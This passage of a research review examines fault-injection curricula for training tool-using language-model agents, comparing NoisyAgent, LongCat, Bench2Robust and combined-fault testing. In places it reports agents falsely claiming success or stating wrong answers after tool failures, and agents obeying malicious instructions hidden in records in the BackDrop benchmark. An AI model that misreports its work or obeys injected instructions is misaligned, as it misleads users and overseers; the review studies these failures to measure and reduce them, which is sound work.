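The pass rates also don't measure how much harm a failure does. In one rollout, the untrained model had already changed a customer's address and exchanged an item when an order lookup returned a schema error. It transferred the customer to a human without retrying, which left a cancellation undone. If a silent error had instead led it to refund the wrong amount, the rollout would also have counted as one failed task. Silent faults can therefore do the most harm to customers even if they lower the pass rate least.

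Explicit faults can also cause hidden harm. In this simulator, a call that returns an error never runs, so retrying is always safe. But a real payment can go through just before the connection times out, and a retry may then charge the customer twice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not simulate errors that leave a request partly completed.

### Other benchmarks give different orders

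Zhu and colleagues found that silent faults were the hardest. They tested nine models on 400 tasks, injecting faults at chosen tools along the route to a solution. They then measured how often the agent recovered, whether by retrying, by taking another route or by stopping when the task was impossible. With a warning in the instructions that tools might fail, the average recovery rates were as follows:

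| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | 81% | 38% |
| **Silent** | 28% | 18% |

The measure differs from Chen and colleagues' pass rate, but that can be only part of the explanation, because task success followed a similar pattern. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% of tasks with explicit transient faults and about 6% with silent ones. A more likely reason is that most of these models are larger than Qwen3-4B and can already handle error messages. The wrong values also came from tools on the solution route, where later calls could depend on them.

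Persistence made silent faults harder only when the agent had some chance of noticing them. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43.3% of tasks with transient silent faults and 34.0% with persistent ones. Without it, the rates were 6.8% and 9.0%. An agent that trusts a wrong value has no reason to retry, so it doesn't matter whether a retry would work.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its types of fault from logs of real conversations between users and agents. In its tests, calls that failed to run lowered the average score the most, to 0.31 out of 1. Incomplete responses and irrelevant extra text were milder. This order is closer to the one for Qwen3-4B without help than to Zhu and colleagues' order.

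Wang and colleagues' ordering may partly reflect how they made the faults. A language model wrote the faulty responses, and the researchers tuned its instructions to lower the performance of one strong reference model, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. Most models' performance also fell more when the faults came in the middle of a task than at the beginning or end, so even a single kind of fault has no fixed severity.

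Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, found the most consistent order. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks and five kinds of fault, each with at least one way to reach the right answer. All 12 models did best with output drift, in which the tool returns the right data in an unexpected format, and worst with invocation errors, in which part of a correct request gets lost or changed on its way to the tool. Average accuracy was 58% with output drift and 26% with invocation errors. The middle of the order varied more, with seven models doing better with failed executions than with conflicting sources and five doing worse.

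Tian and colleagues assigned each kind of fault only to tasks that suited it, so the tasks with invocation errors may simply have been harder. To compare the faults fairly, they would have had to inject every kind into the same tasks.

| Benchmark | Kinds of tool fault | Mildest | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, no help | Six explicit, three silent | Factual error | Server error |
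| Zhu and colleagues | Explicit or silent, transient or persistent | Explicit and transient | Silent and persistent |
| Wang and colleagues | Failed execution; incomplete, wrong, misleading or redundant output | Incomplete or redundant output | Failed execution |
| Tian and colleagues | Changed specification, invocation error, failed execution, output drift, conflicting sources | Output drift | Invocation error |

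### Four ways to order the kinds

A trainer could order faults by type, introducing explicit errors first and silent ones later, because error messages are easier to notice. This order fits Zhu and colleagues' results but is backward for Qwen3-4B without help. The labels are also too broad. A server error can last for one call or for the whole rollout, and in the 20-call example that is the difference between 5% and 64%.

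The trainer could instead order faults by measured success, testing the agent on each kind and starting with those it handles best. This order reflects what the agent can do, but it changes as the agent learns, so the trainer would have to keep measuring. A success rate also counts a harmless handover to a human and a wrong refund as equally bad.

A severity order measured on one model may not hold for another because models have different weaknesses. A model that gives up at the first error does badly with every explicit fault. A model that retries everything does well with transient faults but badly with persistent ones, and a model that accepts tool output without checking it does badly with silent faults. Models also differ in their overall sensitivity to faults. In Wang and colleagues' customer-service tests, tool faults lowered the score of Qwen3-Max with reasoning from 0.87 to 0.56,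 but o3's only from 0.70 to 0.57.

Much of a fault's severity can come from not knowing what has gone wrong. When Tian and colleagues told models what was wrong with the tool after a failed attempt, accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Ten extra rounds without the explanation added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. A given kind of fault will therefore be milder for a model that is better at diagnosing it.

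Tool failures could be ordered **by the recovery they require**, from faults that need a retry, through those that need a different tool, to those where the agent should stop. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) pairs common errors with such responses. After HTTP error 500 (a server error), the agent should retry with growing pauses and give up after three or four attempts. After error 404 (not found), it should check the address and then try another tool. After error 403 (no permission), it should stop at once.

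This order depends least on the model, because the agent's skill doesn't change which routes remain open. But the agent often can't tell the right response from the error message. The first server error looks the same whether the server will recover in a second or stay down all day. Some errors need a different kind of response, such as error 400, where the agent has to correct its own request.

The response to a more severe failure also doesn't include the response to a milder one. RLVE could discard easy problems because its harder ones contained them, but an agent that practices only stopping gets no practice at retrying. An agent that gives up after every error would get the "stop" cases right without learning anything. The trainer would therefore have to keep all three kinds of case in the mixture.

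Tool failures can be ranked by the damage they would do if unnoticed. A wrong account balance would then rank above a wrong weather report. Vuddanti and colleagues measure one part of this, the share of tool failures after which the agent falsely claims success. For Gemma-3 12B, that share fell from 71% to 17% with their method, which combines training on recoveries with a bank of worked examples. The measure doesn't include the harm each false claim would do, which depends on how someone uses the result. A wrong price that may be harmless in a summary would do harm in a payment.

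A damaging fault can be easy to spot, so ordering faults by damage would not necessarily take training from easy to hard. That order would be more useful for deciding which faults to include in a test and how heavily to weight them.

### What if the order is wrong?

An older experiment suggests that a rough order can be good enough. In *Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function*, Bassich, Foglino and colleagues (2020) raised a difficulty number from 0 to 1 as the agent improved, and a separate mapping function turned that number into a task. In a maze with fires and pits, for example, a higher number meant starting farther from the goal.

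Bassich and colleagues then deliberately made the mapping worse. In some versions the tasks stayed in order but the steps between them were uneven, which had little effect on the agent's best score. In another version the mapping was random, so a higher number could put the agent closer to the goal. With the random mapping, the agent learned more slowly and its best score was lower, although it was still improving when training ended.

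A wrong order might do more harm with tool faults. Even the random mapping kept the easiest task at 0 and the hardest at 1, and the agent could always reach the goal from its starting point. A trainer who misjudged tool faults could begin with one the agent cannot yet handle at all, or put an impossible task in the middle of the range.

Bassich and colleagues also used a simulated soccer game in which the attacking team either started with the ball or did not. This setting had no midpoint, much like a kind of fault. They changed it early, at a difficulty of 0.2, while the agent was still exploring widely.

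They also compared two ways of reacting when the agent's performance dropped. Lowering the difficulty directly gave a best scoring rate of 65.7%, while drawing it at random between the lowered level and the highest level so far gave 75.8%. They suspect that lowering the difficulty immediately removes the new condition before the agent has had time to learn it. The same could happen if a trainer introduced authentication errors and removed them as soon as the success rate fell.

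A trainer can avoid such a sudden change by giving each kind of fault its own rate and raising that rate gradually from zero. The trainer then only has to decide how often each kind should occur, not whether an authentication error is worse than a stale value.

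## What happens when tool faults increase as the agent improves?

Language-model agents that train with some faulty rollouts cope better with faults afterward, and they lose little or nothing when every tool works. There is much less evidence that raising the faults gradually helps. Three projects raised them gradually in 2026, namely NoisyAgent, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 and Bench2Robust. Only NoisyAgent compared a rising schedule with a fixed level of faults, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

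### How NoisyAgent raises the noise

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, May 2026) introduced NoisyAgent, which trains an agent on customer-service and booking tasks with two kinds of noise. Tool noise makes a tool return an error, cut its reply short, include wrong information or bury the answer in irrelevant text. User noise makes the simulated customer vague, contradictory or long-winded. A separate language model adds the noise during training. The customer's real goal never changes, so user noise doesn't make a task impossible.

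Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts the same task many times. Some of these rollouts contain noise and the rest are clean. The noisy share starts at zero and never exceeds half.
2. The trainer computes each rollout's advantage by comparing clean rollouts only with clean ones and noisy rollouts only with noisy ones.
3. For each type of noise, the trainer subtracts the success rate in noisy rollouts from the success rate in clean rollouts of the same tasks.
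4. If this gap is below 0.05 (5 percentage points), the trainer raises that type's difficulty and its share of the rollouts. More difficult tool noise means more frequent faults, and more difficult user noise means worse behavior by the customer.

The separate comparison in step 2 stops faults from distorting the advantages. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task, four clean and four noisy, and succeeds in three of the clean ones and one of the noisy ones.

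| Rollout | Advantage in one group of eight | Advantage in two groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, success | +1 | +0.58 |
| Clean, failure | −1 | −1.73 |
| Noisy, success | +1 | +1.73 |
| Noisy, failure | −1 | −0.58 |

With two groups, the credit for a success is three times as large under noise as with working tools, and the penalty for a failure is a third as large. The choice between one group and two matters most when all four clean rollouts succeed and all four noisy ones fail. A single group would then give every noisy rollout an advantage of −1 and discourage whatever the agent did after a fault, including sensible retries. With two groups, every rollout would have an advantage of zero.

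The gate may sometimes open by luck. Chen, Cai and colleagues give the batch size as 32 tasks with 64 rollouts each in their main text, but as 16 tasks with 32 rollouts each in their appendix. If the smaller figures are right, and if half the rollouts are noisy and the agent succeeds about 30% of the time, the gap measured in one batch has a standard error of about 4 points. A true gap of 9 points would then look smaller than 5 about one time in six. The error is larger early in training, when few rollouts are noisy. The schedule has no step that lowers the noise after a lucky pass, but averaging the gap over several batches would make such passes rarer.

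### Results for two models

Chen, Cai and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and tested them on two benchmarks. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. *VitaBench* (2025) covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. The noisy tests used AgentNoiseBench's versions of both benchmarks. The team also trained each model without noise using GSPO, a variant of GRPO that NoisyAgent builds on. The table gives the average success rate over the six domains.

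| Model | Training | Test without noise | Test with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSPO, no noise | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | GSPO, no noise | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% |

NoisyAgent beat GSPO in the noisy tests by about 4 points with the smaller model and 5 with the larger. It also scored 1 to 2 points higher without noise, so training with faults did no measurable harm to ordinary performance. NoisyAgent had the highest score in every domain, with both models and in both kinds of test. That consistency is more convincing than any single result, but the six scores for each model are not independent because they come from the same trained agent.

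The noisy tests somewhat favor NoisyAgent because their noise resembles the noise it was trained on. AgentNoiseBench uses the same kinds of faulty tool replies, and several researchers worked on both projects. The results are therefore better evidence about familiar kinds of faults than about new ones.

The agents may also have seen some of the test tasks. The main text describes synthetic training tasks, but according to the appendix, training used tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench. The GSPO agents trained on the same tasks, so the comparison between methods is still reasonable, but all the trained agents might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

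It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from handling tool faults, because user noise rises during training as well and the noisy test scores combine the two. Wang and colleagues found in AgentNoiseBench that tool noise generally does more damage. On τ²-Bench, for example, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 0.81 to 0.61 with tool noise and to 0.72 with user noise. An agent could still improve on the combined test by learning to handle confusing users while remaining poor at recovering from tool faults.

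Chen, Cai and colleagues describe one failure in detail. A customer asks to return a keyboard and a mouse from two different orders, and the tools intermittently return errors and corrupted data. The untrained model identifies the customer, finds both orders and gets confirmation. It then starts recommending desk lamps and never processes either return. NoisyAgent gathers the same information and processes both returns.

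In the shop domain, NoisyAgent succeeded on 23 noisy tasks that the untrained model failed. In 78% of them, the untrained model collected everything it needed but left out the decisive action. However, the untrained model had no reinforcement learning for these tasks, so training without noise might have corrected much of the same behavior.

### How much does the rising schedule add?

Chen, Cai and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time and measured the success rate of the resulting Qwen3-8B agents on VitaBench's food-delivery tasks, with and without noise. Each agent attempted each of the 100 tasks four times, so one percentage point is four successes.

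| Version | Success with noise | Successes out of 400 | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 86 | 22.25% |
| Fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 80 | 21.50% |
| No noise in training | 16.00% | 64 | 21.25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 53 | 14.75% |
| No training | 11.75% | 47 | 13.75% |

Compared with training without noise, training with noise raised the noisy-test score by 4 points at fixed difficulty and by 5.5 points when the difficulty rose during training. The rising schedule therefore added 1.5 points, or six successes in 400 attempts. If the attempts were independent, two equally good agents would typically differ by 2 or 3 points by chance. Training again from a different random start could change the scores further.

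The tasks were also very hard for a model this small. VitaBench excluded models with fewer than 32 billion parameters from its tests for that reason. When an agent fails four-fifths of its attempts, there are few successes for comparing two training methods. The difference between fixed noise and no noise is also inconclusive in this one domain, but it is supported by the main results, where training with noise did better in all six domains.

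The comparison also depends on the fixed level of noise. If the team chose a poor level, the comparison would overstate the schedule's benefit. A carefully chosen level might do just as well as the schedule, but someone would have to search for it, and an adaptive rule should make that search unnecessary. The ablation doesn't test the gate either. A schedule that raised the noise at set times, without measuring the agent, might have reached the same score.

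Keeping some rollouts clean made a much larger difference. An agent trained with noise in every rollout did worse in the noisy test than an agent trained without noise. It also scored only 1 point more than the untrained model in the clean test, so it had learned very little.

Chen, Cai and colleagues conclude that uncontrolled noise destabilizes training. A lack of successful rollouts may be part of the reason, since groups in which every attempt fails provide no training signal. But the benchmark's noise lowered the untrained model's success rate only from 13.75% to 11.75%, so this could fully explain the instability only if the training noise was much harsher. Removing the clean rollouts also removes the clean success rate that the gate needs for its comparison, so this version may have lost the normal schedule as well as the clean practice.

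The training curves for the same domain suggest that the benefit takes time to appear. NoisyAgent and the noise-free baseline score similarly at first because NoisyAgent's early rollouts are mostly clean. NoisyAgent's score can dip slightly when noise first appears, then rises above the baseline's, mainly in the noisy test. A researcher who stopped training soon after the first faults could wrongly conclude that the faults were harmful.

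### The same kind of schedule in a much larger model

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) from Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, describes a similar schedule at a far larger scale. The model has 560 billion parameters, uses about 27 billion of them for each token, and trained in more than 10,000 simulated tool environments across more than 20 domains.

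Meituan measured how much performance differed between versions of the same task with and without noise. Whenever the model performed well enough at the current level, the trainer made the noise harder and more varied. The noise again included awkward user instructions and faulty tools, and Meituan designed it to keep every task solvable. The table gives success rates before reinforcement learning, after training without noise and after training with it.

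| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0% | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3% | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| τ²-Bench with noise | 58.8% | 62.2% | 67.1% |

Much of what the model learned with reliable tools and clear instructions did not carry over to the noisy tests. On VitaBench, training without noise raised the ordinary score by 18.6 points but the noisy score by only 7. Training with noise raised the noisy score by 14.2 points, about twice as much, without lowering the ordinary score.

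The table compares noise with no noise, so it doesn't test the schedule. Meituan could have obtained the same improvement from a fixed amount of noise, as NoisyAgent nearly did on the delivery tasks.

The LongCat and NoisyAgent results are not independent, because Meituan staff worked on both projects. Meituan researchers also helped create VitaBench and AgentNoiseBench. Together, the results show that this kind of training can help models of very different sizes. To confirm the effect, another team would have to repeat the experiment, preferably with its own faults and tests.

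A later comparison in *Agent-Reflex* (2026), which presents a rival training method, doesn't fill that gap. It lists NoisyAgent's 8-billion-parameter model at 25.9% overall and its own at 29.1%. Its scores for NoisyAgent under noise match averages of results that Chen, Cai and colleagues had already published, so they were probably copied from their paper.

### Bench2Robust's five phases

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon built a curriculum around what the agent has to do after a fault. They introduced it in August 2026 with the BENCH2ROBUST fault-injection software. Unlike the Meituan projects, it adds noise only to tools.

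Under random faults, an agent's score depends partly on whether the faults happen to clear. The team therefore fixed the available ways out at the start of each rollout, using three scenarios:

- **Retry.** Calls can fail at random, but no necessary tool stays blocked, so the original route remains open.
- **Switch.** One tool stays blocked for the whole rollout and another can do the same job. For example, if the agent can't look up a product by its number, it can search by name.
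- **No way through.** Every route to a solution stays blocked, and the agent should hand the task to a human.

Tools that are not blocked still fail at random. The team added five alternative tools to the online shop's original 16 to create enough chances to switch. The mix of scenarios and the maximum number of random faults per rollout change across the five phases.

| Phase | Most random faults | Retry / switch / no way through | Condition for moving on |
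|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% / 0 / 0 | Average reward above 0.25 for three rounds |
| 2 | 2 | 80% / 20% / 0 | Switching rate and success rate both above 25% |
| 3 | 5 | 60% / 40% / 0 | Switching rate and success rate both above 25% |
| 4 | 5 | 40% / 50% / 10% | Hands over more than half of the impossible tasks, takes fewer than 15 turns and gets no worse at the other scenarios |
| 5 | 5 | 30% / 45% / 25% | Training ends |

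The fault rate stays at 40% of calls, and only the cap rises. With a cap of two, the second random fault arrives on average at about the fifth call, and the tools then work normally except for any that are blocked. With a cap of five, random faults continue until about the twelfth call, close to the end of a typical rollout. The higher cap also brings faults into the middle of the task, where Wang and colleagues found they do the most harm.

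The early conditions may be easy to meet. Each task has 16 rollouts, eight clean and eight faulty. If the averages include the clean ones, an untrained model that completes 64% of clean tasks would average 32% success, above the required 25%, even if it failed every faulty rollout. Its average reward would probably be high enough too, because a completed task normally earns close to 1. The agent would then only have to meet the requirement to switch tools.

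Bench2Robust also puts all 16 rollouts into one group when it calculates advantages, so the agent loses credit when faults spoil a rollout. NoisyAgent avoids this problem by using separate groups. In Bench2Robust, partial credit for the required actions reduces the problem by distinguishing between failed attempts. Neither paper compares the two ways of grouping.

### What the agent kept without the advice

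During training, the model's instructions included the recovery advice described earlier. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested the model with and without that advice on 402 tasks it had not trained on. The comparison shows how much of the recovery behavior the model had learned and how much still depended on the advice.

| Model | Clean tools | Faults, original tools | Faults, alternative tools added |
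|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained, with advice | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, with advice | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 58.3% | 33.3% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with advice | 57.2% | 39.3% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.8% | 37.4% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, with advice | 59.4% | 41.4% | 44.6% |

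Without advice, training raised the smaller model's success under faults by 6.3 points with the original tools and 6.9 with the alternatives. Its score with clean tools hardly changed, so it probably learned something specific about faults and didn't just get better at the tasks. The larger model gained 4.1 and 2.8 points.

For the smaller model, advice alone added 16.8 points with the original tools, and training then added another 3.9. Part of the gain from advice comes from information that a deployed agent might not have, because the software updated the advice after each test task based on whether the benchmark scored the task as a success. Most of the gain remained without these updates on a larger set that included the training tasks, where the untrained model scored 23.2% without advice, 37.8% with fixed advice and 41.6% with updated advice.

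Training on shop tasks helped the smaller model only slightly on other tasks. Without advice, its success rate under faults rose from 30.7% to 33.4% on airline tasks, from 13.5% to 15.0% on a general tool-calling benchmark, and from 19.3% to 20.2% on phone-company tasks. Gains this small could easily be due to chance, although all three rates rose.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues report no training run that removes only the five phases. They compare the full method with plain GRPO, which scored 23.0% under faults on the larger set, about the same as no training. The full method scored 45.9%, but it had the advice in both training and testing, while plain GRPO had it in neither. Most of the gap could come from the advice. The results support the combination as a whole, but they don't show whether using the same mixture of scenarios from the beginning would have worked as well.

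Each trained model also comes from a single training run. The team repeated the smaller model's test with five random seeds, so its 6.3-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance in which faults occurred. A second training run could still produce a better or worse agent.

### How the gates differ from ADR's

| | ADR | NoisyAgent | Bench2Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure** | Score with one setting at its boundary | Clean success minus noisy success | Reward, success rate and particular behaviors |
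| **Condition for harder training** | A high enough score | A gap below 5 points | All the conditions for the phase |
| **Response to a poor result** | Moves the boundary back | Keeps the noise as it is | Stays in the same phase |
| **Size of a change** | A small step in one setting | A step in one type of noise | A jump to a new mixture |

NoisyAgent's relative gap has a clear advantage over an absolute gate when tasks are hard, because it separates the effect of noise from task difficulty. After training, its 8-billion-parameter model completed only 5% of VitaBench's travel tasks, even without noise. An absolute gate that required, say, 50% success would never open on these tasks, however well the agent handled faults.

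The drawback is that a weak agent can pass because it completes few tasks even without noise. The untrained Qwen3-8B completed 22.6% of phone-company tasks without noise and 21.1% with it, a gap of 1.5 points. Its gap was below 5 points in four of the six domains at the benchmark's full level of noise, before any training in recovery.

A capable agent can improve and still fail the same test. On shop tasks, NoisyAgent's training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate under noise from 24.1% to 36.4%. Its clean success rate rose by the same amount, so the gap between the two stayed at 11.2 points. The gap can also shrink because the agent gets worse. If clean success falls from 40% to 33% while noisy success stays at 30%, the gap drops from 10 points to 3 and the gate opens.

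A trainer could guard against both errors by requiring a minimum clean success rate and measuring the share of clean performance that the agent keeps under noise. On the shop tasks, that share rose from 68% to 76%. Neither NoisyAgent nor LongCat used such a gate, so it is only a suggestion.

A relative gap also works badly with impossible tasks. Suppose an agent completes 60% of clean tasks and 10% of its noisy rollouts have no solution. Even if noise did no harm in the other rollouts, the gap would be 6 points and NoisyAgent's gate would stay shut. Bench2Robust avoids this by checking separately how often the agent hands over the impossible tasks. Its conditions can also show whether an agent has started to switch tools, which a success rate alone can't.

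Bench2Robust changes several settings at once between phases, so if performance falls, the trainer can't tell which change caused it. Between the second and third phases, for example, the cap on random faults rises from two to five and the share of switching tasks doubles. ADR's small steps make such jumps less likely, although its boundary tests also depend on the ranges of the other settings.

Of the three, only ADR makes training easier again after a poor result. NoisyAgent has less need to do this, because at least half its rollouts are always clean and the agent can keep learning from them. But if the noisy rollouts become so hard that they all fail, the agent learns nothing about recovery from them, and the schedule has no way to lower the noise to a useful level.

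Training can lower noise as well as raise it, just as SCALER lowers the difficulty of reasoning problems when a model struggles. *DenoiseRL* (2026) gives a model the beginning of a failed solution to recover from, and adjusts the amount of flawed text up or down for each problem. A similar rule could adjust the fault rate for each tool task, so that a task with many calls could have a different rate from a task with two.

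## What happens when several kinds of fault widen at once?

An agent can pass a separate test for every kind of fault and still fail when the faults occur together. ADR can easily fail to detect this because boundary sampling tests one setting at its boundary while the others vary, so it seldom tests several extremes together. No experiment published up to December 2026 appears to have widened separate ranges for several kinds of tool fault and then tested the combination. NoisyAgent comes closest, with a gate for each type of noise. The arguments for and against separate ranges therefore rely on arithmetic and on tests of finished agents.

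### How rarely extremes coincide

Akkaya and colleagues drew each setting independently and uniformly from its range, so a given setting falls in the top tenth of its range in 10% of ordinary rollouts. Two given settings both do so in 1% of these rollouts (0.1²), and four given settings all do so in 0.01% (0.1⁴).

Each boundary test holds one setting at its limit, and each decision uses 240 such tests. If there is only one other setting, it falls in the top tenth of its range in about 24 of them. With three others, all three fall in their top tenths in one test in a thousand, so about four decisions in five would include no test with every setting near its limit.

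### When two faults use up the same time

Suppose a task needs ten successful tool calls, one after another, and must finish within 240 seconds. Each timeout takes 30 seconds, after which the agent retries the call. If replies take 20 seconds and nothing times out, the task takes 200 seconds and always succeeds. If replies take 5 seconds, the successful calls take 50 seconds and leave time for six timeouts. At a 20% timeout rate, only 3% of rollouts have more than six timeouts and fail.

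When both problems occur together, the successful calls take 200 seconds, which leaves time for only one timeout. The chance of at most one timeout is 0.8¹⁰ × (1 + 10 × 0.2), or 32%.

Now suppose ADR has widened the timeout rate to 0–20% and the reply time to 5–20 seconds.

| Test | Timeout rate | Reply time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts alone | 20% | 5 seconds | 97% |
| Slow replies alone | 0 | 20 seconds | 100% |
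| Ordinary training rollouts | 0–20% | 5–20 seconds | 91% |
| Boundary test for timeouts | 20% | 5–20 seconds | 73% |
| Boundary test for reply time | 0–20% | 20 seconds | 69% |
| Both at their limits | 20% | 20 seconds | 32% |

The boundary tests detect part of the problem, since success with slow replies drops from 100% to 69% once timeouts vary too. But both boundary scores are more than twice the success rate at the corner, where both settings are at their limits. If the gate required 65% success, ADR would widen both ranges again.

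A retry limit shared across kinds of fault has the same effect. An agent with three retries can recover from three timeouts or three rate-limit errors, but not from two of each.

An agent can score low at the corner even when it has nothing more to learn. In this example, it responds correctly to every timeout and fails only the impossible rollouts there. If some calls could run at the same time, the agent might learn to finish sooner. A trainer therefore has to check whether the rollouts at the corner are solvable before using the corner in a gate.

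### When one fault hides another

An early failure can make a later fault look harmless. Suppose an agent has to log in and then look up a price, and it accepts every wrong price it receives. If the price is wrong in 30% of rollouts, the agent succeeds in 70%.

Suppose a persistent login error also blocks 40% of rollouts at the start, and the agent gets credit for handing those tasks to a human. It meets a wrong price in only 18% of all rollouts (30% of the remaining 60%), so its success rate rises to 82%. A gate set at 80% would allow more wrong prices, although the agent has learned nothing about them. If handovers earned no credit, the success rate would be 42%, and the gate would stay shut mainly because of the login errors.

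Permanent blocks can hide other faults in this way in Bench2Robust. A blocked tool always returns the same refusal, so it never returns a stale or wrong value. Agents respond differently to the two kinds of fault. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected nine types of fault into tasks with real files and databases. When faults returned partial data, agents stated a wrong answer as fact in up to 38% of runs, but after firm refusals they tended to admit that they had failed. An early refusal could therefore stop an agent before it reached the partial data that would have misled it.

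A trainer can reduce this error by recording which faults the agent met. Lia and Dipta (2026) did this in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* for several hazards, including malicious instructions hidden in records. When all the hazards were present, agents followed the hidden instructions in 10.2% of all runs and in 19.5% of the runs in which they had read them.

### What tests of combined faults have found

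Many experiments avoid combining faults. Kraishan injected one fault per run, and Kaynar and colleagues tested one type of fault at a time. Wang and colleagues report separate scores for user noise and tool noise but none for both together. Zhu and colleagues allow only one fault in each group of interchangeable tools, so an agent never finds that the substitute has failed too. These choices make it easier to tell what caused a failure, and Zhu and colleagues' rule also helps keep tasks solvable.

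Lia and Dipta's benchmark, BackDrop, is the closest test of a combination. They took 618 tasks in simulated apps and added four hazards, first one at a time and then together:

- a message in which someone other than the user asks for a change to the task
- instructions hidden in a record
- a request to change something in an app that the task doesn't involve
- an error that doesn't say whether the agent's last change went through

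Across 16 models, the average success rate was 69.5% without hazards and 31.3% with all four, a loss of 38.2 points. The losses from each hazard tested alone add up to 67.3 points. If the hazards had acted independently, success would have fallen to about 21%, so they often caused failures on the same tasks. In the time-limit example, success is instead lower than independent effects would predict, at 32% rather than 97%. Separate tests therefore can't show whether a combination will do better or worse than independence predicts.

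Four of the models did better with all four hazards than with the unauthorized message alone. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, succeeded on 56.0% of tasks with all four and 45.6% with only the message. Several odd requests at once may have made it more suspicious.

Of the failures in the combined runs, 18.9% did not occur when the same model faced each hazard alone. Lia and Dipta treat this figure as an upper limit, and some of these failures are probably due to chance. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

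Only one of BackDrop's hazards is a tool fault, so it provides little evidence about combinations of tool faults, such as timeouts with stale data. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, combined tool faults with reworded instructions. Success fell from 96.9% with neither to 84.0% with both.

Gupta also compared single types of tool fault with a mixture at the same overall fault rate. The agents succeeded in 79 of 80 attempts with timeouts alone, 78 with partial responses, 75 with rate limits and 77 with the mixture. Gupta suggests that variety may help agents adapt, but differences of one to four attempts could easily be due to chance. The mixture also replaced some faults with others instead of adding more, so we would expect a score near the middle.

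### The cost of a separate gate for each fault

Suppose a trainer varies ten fault settings and runs 100 test rollouts before each decision about a boundary. The lower boundaries can stay at zero, so one round of decisions covers only the ten upper boundaries and takes 1,000 rollouts. With OpenAI's 240 rollouts per decision, it would take 2,400.

Boundary tests add much less overhead when their rollouts are also used for training. Akkaya and colleagues did this for the robot hand's policy, but not for its vision networks, because new images take little compute to make. If half of all rollouts are boundary tests and none of them count toward training, the agent needs twice as many rollouts for the same amount of practice. If they do count, the only loss is whatever the agent would have learned better from ordinary conditions.

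Even with reuse, the rounds take time. Bench2Robust's training used 256 rollouts per step and made three passes through 937 tasks, or about 176 steps. If half of the rollouts had been boundary tests, each round for ten settings would have taken about eight steps, so the whole run would have fit about 22 rounds. At one percentage point per round, a fault rate that started at zero could not have passed 22%.

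Under GRPO, all the attempts in a group should face the same boundary setting. Otherwise, differences in their scores will partly reflect which setting each attempt happened to get. Thirteen groups of eight attempts would provide 104 test scores, but from only 13 tasks.

### Ways to test or limit combinations

The costs below again assume ten settings and 100 rollouts for each condition tested.

| Method | Test rollouts per round | Main weakness |
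|---|---|---|
| Separate boundary tests | 1,000 | Several extremes seldom coincide |
| Joint gate on ordinary rollouts | 100, all from normal training | A high average can hide a bad corner |
| All settings at their upper limits | 100 | The task may be impossible |
| Each pair at its upper limits | 4,500 | Misses problems that need three faults |
| Every corner | 102,400 | Too expensive |
| Correlated sampling | None extra | Requires knowing which faults coincide |
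| A cap on faults | None extra | Removes the hardest combinations |

Testing every corner, meaning every combination of settings that are each either mild or at their limit, is practical only with a few settings. Four settings have 16 corners, while ten have 1,024. Muratore and colleagues likewise warn that the time needed to estimate average performance grows exponentially with the number of randomized settings. Testing only the harshest corner takes little compute, but a poor score there doesn't show which faults caused it.

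**A joint gate** widens the ranges only if overall success is high enough. It can use ordinary training rollouts, but in the time-limit example it would record 91% success and fail to detect the problem. It works better as an extra check on the harshest combination of faults that is still solvable.

**Pairwise testing**, which covers every pair of settings, comes from software engineering. *TestifAI* and other work on combinatorial testing assume that most failures come from interactions among only a few settings. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which pairwise testing could detect over 70% of software faults, while testing every combination of three settings could detect about 90%. Nobody has shown that the same percentages apply to agents.

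Testers can cover many pairs together with a covering array, which *TestifAI* (2026) describes as a minimal set of tests that includes every combination of levels for each pair. Ten settings with two levels each need only six conditions, or 600 rollouts at 100 per condition. One such array keeps every setting mild in one condition and puts six settings at their limits in each of the other five. If an agent fails all five, testers might not be able to tell which pair was responsible. Testing the 45 pairs separately takes more rollouts but identifies the pair.

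A trainer can avoid most of that testing by pairing only the faults that use up the same time, retries or calls. If three of the ten settings do this, they form three pairs, which need 300 rollouts.

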